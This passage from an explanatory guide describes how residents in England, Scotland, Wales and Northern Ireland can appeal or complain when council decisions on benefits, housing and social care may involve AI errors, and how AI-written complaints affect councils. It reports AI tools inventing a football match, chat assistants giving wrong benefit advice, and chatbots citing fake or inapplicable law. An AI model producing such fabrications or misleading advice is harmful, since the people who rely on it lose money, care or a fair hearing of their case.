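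A council can also deny using AI in good faith and be wrong. PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament after admitting a major and controversial policy* reports that the head of West Midlands Police told MPs the force did not use AI, then discovered that a report used to ban visiting football fans had included a non-existent match because of Microsoft Copilot. A council whose staff all have Copilot could easily give Jean the same mistaken denial.

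### Appeals, reviews and complaints

Jean's options depend on the type of help she wants, whatever software the council used. The table shows the main routes in England.

| Decision | First step | Next step | Powers at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit | Ask the council to reconsider, or appeal, within one month | First-tier Tribunal | Can replace the decision |
| Council tax reduction | Write to the council, which has two months to reply | Valuation Tribunal, within two months of the reply, or four months of the letter if there is no reply | Can correct the award under the council's scheme |
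| Hardship payment | Internal review, with a deadline set by the council | Ombudsman, normally within 12 months; or judicial review, promptly and within three months | Ombudsman can recommend a remedy; court can quash an unlawful decision |
| Homelessness | Ask for a review within 21 days | County court, within 21 days of the review decision | Can confirm, quash or vary the decision, on legal grounds only |
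| Adult social care | Complain to the council within 12 months | Ombudsman or judicial review, with the same limits as for hardship payments | Same as for hardship payments |

Appealing to a tribunal is the most useful way to correct a software error, because tribunals can look at the facts again. Suppose the benefits software records Jean's pension as £220 a week when she gets £200, and her income is above the allowance either way. The First-tier Tribunal can use the right figure and add £13 a week to her award (0.65 × £20). She doesn't have to prove how the mistake happened. If she has a good reason for appealing late, the tribunal can accept her appeal up to 12 months after the usual deadline. The Valuation Tribunal can correct her council tax reduction in a similar way, but it can't rewrite the council's scheme, even if the scheme is harsh.

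Residents can't appeal adult social care decisions to a tribunal. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman looks for fault in how a council acted and considers whether that fault caused the person an injustice. If the Ombudsman finds no fault in how the council made a decision, it can't question the outcome. In a judicial review, a court might order Jean's council to decide again, but it would not normally decide how many hours of care she needs.

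Section 72 of the Care Act lets ministers set up appeals against care decisions, but it still appears not to be in force. The official text, *Care Act 2014, Section 72* (2014), marked it as "prospective" in a version checked to August 2024, and no appeal regulations seem to have followed.

A disabled woman known as HL went to court over the government's delay in introducing Care Act appeals. According to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court dismisses legal challenge over government failure to implement Care Act*, the government decided in 2016 to introduce the appeals but shelved them in December 2021. HL's council had cut her care from 21 hours a week to 10.5, and she said she struggled to wash, take her medication and look after her son. She argued that complaints, the ombudsman and judicial review could not decide the merits of a dispute like hers. The judge rejected her case, partly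 because she was "not without remedies".

That may be legally right, but it doesn't answer her practical complaint. If a social worker considers all the evidence and reasonably but mistakenly concludes that Jean can manage at night, nobody outside the council can replace that conclusion with a better one. Any reform may have to wait for the independent commission on adult social care, which is due to make final recommendations by summer 2027, according to CMS's *Prime Minister announces major social care reform programme*.

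Scotland gives residents more scope to challenge decisions in two areas. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman can change a council's decision on a Scottish Welfare Fund grant, and it can examine the merits of social workers' professional judgements. Scottish homelessness applicants can ask for a review, but after that they can only go to court through judicial review. Council tax reduction appeals go to the First-tier Tribunal for Scotland.

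In Wales, a resident who is unhappy with the first reply to a social care complaint can have the complaint independently investigated, and can then take it to the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales. In Northern Ireland, a resident can complain about their care to the health and social care trust, and then to the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsman. The Housing Executive reviews homelessness decisions there before any appeal to the county court.

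### Jean's missing need at night

Suppose the council finds Jean ineligible because her AI-drafted assessment left out her remark about needing help at night. Her daughter notices the omission when Jean's copy of the assessment arrives.

Jean can start by asking the council to correct the record. Data protection law lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. The council normally has a month to respond. It may argue that the assessment accurately records what the social worker thought, but it would find it harder to refuse to add what Jean said.

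Adding the missing sentence doesn't make her eligible, so she should use the same letter to ask the council to reconsider its decision. She should also say that she needs help now, because the Care Act lets a council meet urgent needs before it finishes an assessment. The transcript would be her best evidence. If the council has deleted it, she could keep a diary of her nights for two weeks and ask her daughter to write down what she has seen.

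If the council refuses, Jean can make a formal complaint. The council must acknowledge it within three working days, but a full answer can take up to six months. The time limit for judicial review is three months, so she could miss it while she waits. If her situation is serious, she should get legal advice without waiting for the council's reply. The threat of court action can bring a quick result. In the Wandsworth housing benefit case, the council conceded within two days of hearing from the woman's lawyers.

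The ombudsman would ask what Jean told the social worker and what the social worker did with it. If the transcript contains the remark and nobody considered it, the ombudsman would probably find fault. It wouldn't need to decide whether the language model or the social worker was mainly to blame, because the council is responsible for the assessment. Jean's complaint would be much weaker if the social worker had discussed her nights with her and recorded a good reason for thinking she could use a commode alone.

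The ombudsman already deals with similar failures in cases that don't mention AI. Bournemouth, Christchurch and Poole Council assessed a woman as needing two hours of social support a week, then left those hours out of her budget from October 2025 to January 2026. The ombudsman found fault, according to CASCAIDr's *Bournemouth, Christchurch and Poole Council criticised for delay in Adult Social Care* (2026). The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Camden (25 003 613)* (2026) reports that the council failed to assess a family's needs properly and agreed to apologise and make a payment.

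For Jean, a good remedy would be a corrected record, a new decision and some recognition of the care she missed. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman can only recommend these, but councils carry out 99.9% of its recommendations, according to its *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*. Getting an investigation is a larger obstacle. Local Government Lawyer reported that in 2025/26 the ombudsman decided 22,006 complaints, investigated 4,335 of them and upheld 3,707. That is 86% of the complaints it investigated and 17% of all those it decided.

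Some people complain too early, use the wrong route or find out about a problem too late. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman declined to investigate a complaint about temporary accommodation in Hackney partly because the woman was already using her right to a review, according to a summary in its *Decision search*. In the ombudsman's *Nottingham City Council (25 000 183)*, the investigator looked only at the 12 months before the complaint and saw no good reason to go back further. If Jean discovered the omission after three years, she would have to persuade the ombudsman to make an exception for the earlier period.

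### Wrong advice from a chat assistant

Jean can't appeal against a chat assistant's wrong answer about housing benefit, but she should claim as soon as she discovers the mistake and ask the council to backdate the claim. For people of pension age, housing benefit can normally cover up to three months before the claim. If Jean was entitled to £107 a week and the wrong answer delayed her claim by eight months, backdating would recover three of those months and leave her about £2,300 short.

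Jean could complain to the council about the rest and then go to the ombudsman, because wrong advice can count as fault. She would need to show what the assistant told her and that she would otherwise have claimed. A screenshot would help a great deal, since the council may not keep the conversation. Her complaint would be much stronger if she gave her age and the assistant still told her she couldn't claim than if she asked only whether "people" could claim.

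The council might reply that the assistant warned her to check its answers, which is relevant but seems a weak defence if the only obvious place to check was the same website. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misled by its chatbot about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that he could have found the right rule elsewhere on its site. That decision has no force in the UK and concerned a private company, but an ombudsman could sensibly take a similar view of a council.

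### Why there are so few rulings

No UK ombudsman, tribunal or court appears to have published a decision about a council's use of a chat assistant, AI transcription tool or predictive model in a welfare decision. The courts have ruled on care budget formulas, which were simpler tools. The closest recent case to involve AI may be *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a homelessness case in which the claimant's lawyers cited judgments that didn't exist. Lawyers from Sharpe Pritchard, writing in Local Government Lawyer, attribute the citations to AI. The case was not about the council's own use of AI.

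This absence is weak evidence that the tools work well. The First-tier Tribunal doesn't routinely publish its housing benefit decisions, and councils often settle strong cases before a hearing. Even a published decision may not mention AI, because the ombudsman can find that an assessment was inadequate without asking whether AI wrote it. Some people never get the chance to object. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Challenging adult social care decisions in England and Wales* reports that some people who gave evidence believed councils sometimes review care without the person knowing.

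A rough calculation shows how few errors might reach the ombudsman. Suppose 20 people a year in one council end up with a seriously wrong record because of an AI draft. If half of them notice, half of those complain, and a quarter of the complaints go on to the ombudsman, it would receive 1.25 complaints a year. At the 2025/26 rate, it would investigate about one in five:

20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 investigations a year

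That is one investigation every four years, and the decision might not mention the tool. The shares of people who notice and complain are invented, and the real shares could be much lower among people who are ill or afraid of losing their care.

### Complaints written with AI

AI may be making it easier for people to complain. In Rhondda Cynon Taf, second-stage complaints about social services, which an independent investigator examines, rose from 4 in 2024/25 to 20 in 2025/26. According to Lewis in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, the council thinks AI tools contributed because they are easy to use. The council does not seem to have counted how many of the 20 complaints involved them.

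The council upheld, at least in part, 14 of the 19 second-stage complaints with a recorded outcome, so most had some substance, whether a person or AI wrote them. The number of first-stage complaints stayed about the same, at 157 in 2025/26, so AI may mainly be helping people to persist after an unsatisfactory reply. However, the numbers are small, and a few difficult cases could account for much of the change.

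Newport's figures also suggest that AI is helping people with reasonable complaints. Thomas's *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* quotes figures from the council's leader, Dimitri Batrouni, who reported a 90% rise in "valid" complaints that appeared to be AI-assisted and a 77% rise in "non-valid" ones. But the published figures don't include the number of complaints of each kind, and "valid" may mean only that a message qualified as a complaint under the council's policy. Staff also had to guess which residents had used AI.

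Other complaints bodies have found widespread use of AI in complaints. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, found signs of AI in 51% of a sample of complaint files, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026). Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service put the share at up to a third in its own sample. The Service warned of delays while staff check false claims, but also thought AI could help some vulnerable and neurodivergent people explain their problems.

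A chatbot can weaken a good complaint by citing law that doesn't apply. Ceredigion has changed its complaints policy to warn residents about this after seeing complaints that relied on legislation from other parts of the UK, according to The National Wales' *Ceredigion Council warns AI‑generated complaints may mislead*. If Jean lived there and relied on the Care Act's eligibility rules in her letter, she would be citing English law. An officer might spend an hour explaining why the Act didn't apply and overlook her genuine need for help at night.

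The length of complaints is also a problem. Deborah Evans, who heads a body representing council lawyers, told the Guardian that complaints used to be about two pages long and are now mostly around ten times that, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). She hears from many councils, but this is her impression rather than a measurement. *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge* (Eichler, 2026) reports that Wiltshire received 783 formal complaints in 2025/26, up 27% in a year. If half of them were 20 pages long instead of two, with 500 words to a page, reading them at 240 words a minute would take staff about 245 extra hours, or six to seven weeks of one person's time. Checking invented cases and working out what the person wants would take more time.

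It is unclear how much of the wider rise in complaints is due to AI. Complaints to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman rose by 33% in 2025/26, and those about benefits and tax by 65%. The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, blamed a growing gap between what residents expect and what they receive. In January 2026, the organisation was still trying to establish why demand was rising, according to its *News from the Ombudsman* (2026). Poor services and AI could both be responsible, since AI lets people act more quickly on grievances they already have.

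The benefits of letting residents use AI to write complaints probably outweigh the extra work for councils. Many people who depend on care are too tired or unsure of themselves to write a formal letter, and councils can reduce the workload without shutting them out. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* promises to treat all complaints equally, however people write them. It suggests prompts that tell a chatbot to put events in date order and use only the facts the person has supplied. North Devon Council's *Helpful AI prompts for writing your complaint or general enquiries* offers similar prompts and advises against asking AI for legal arguments. Following that advice would prevent many false citations, but it could also lead Jean to omit her best point, that a second unmet outcome could make her eligible. She would do better to ask an advice charity to check the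 law than to leave it out.

Councils are also using AI to answer complaints. Thomas reports in *Council warns residents over using AI to write complaints* that Newport's policy allows AI to be used for drafting letters, while officers investigate each complaint, decide the outcome and review any AI-written text. Wiltshire uses AI for administration so that officers can concentrate on investigating. These uses are reasonable when a letter only needs to explain clearly a decision that an officer has already made.

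The Sharpe Pritchard lawyers warn that an AI-assisted reply to an AI-assisted complaint may compound errors, and Batrouni wants Newport to avoid such exchanges. If Jean complains that an AI draft left out one sentence about the night, a summary of her 20-page letter could leave out the same sentence. The investigating officer should read the letter itself and ring Jean if the main point isn't clear.
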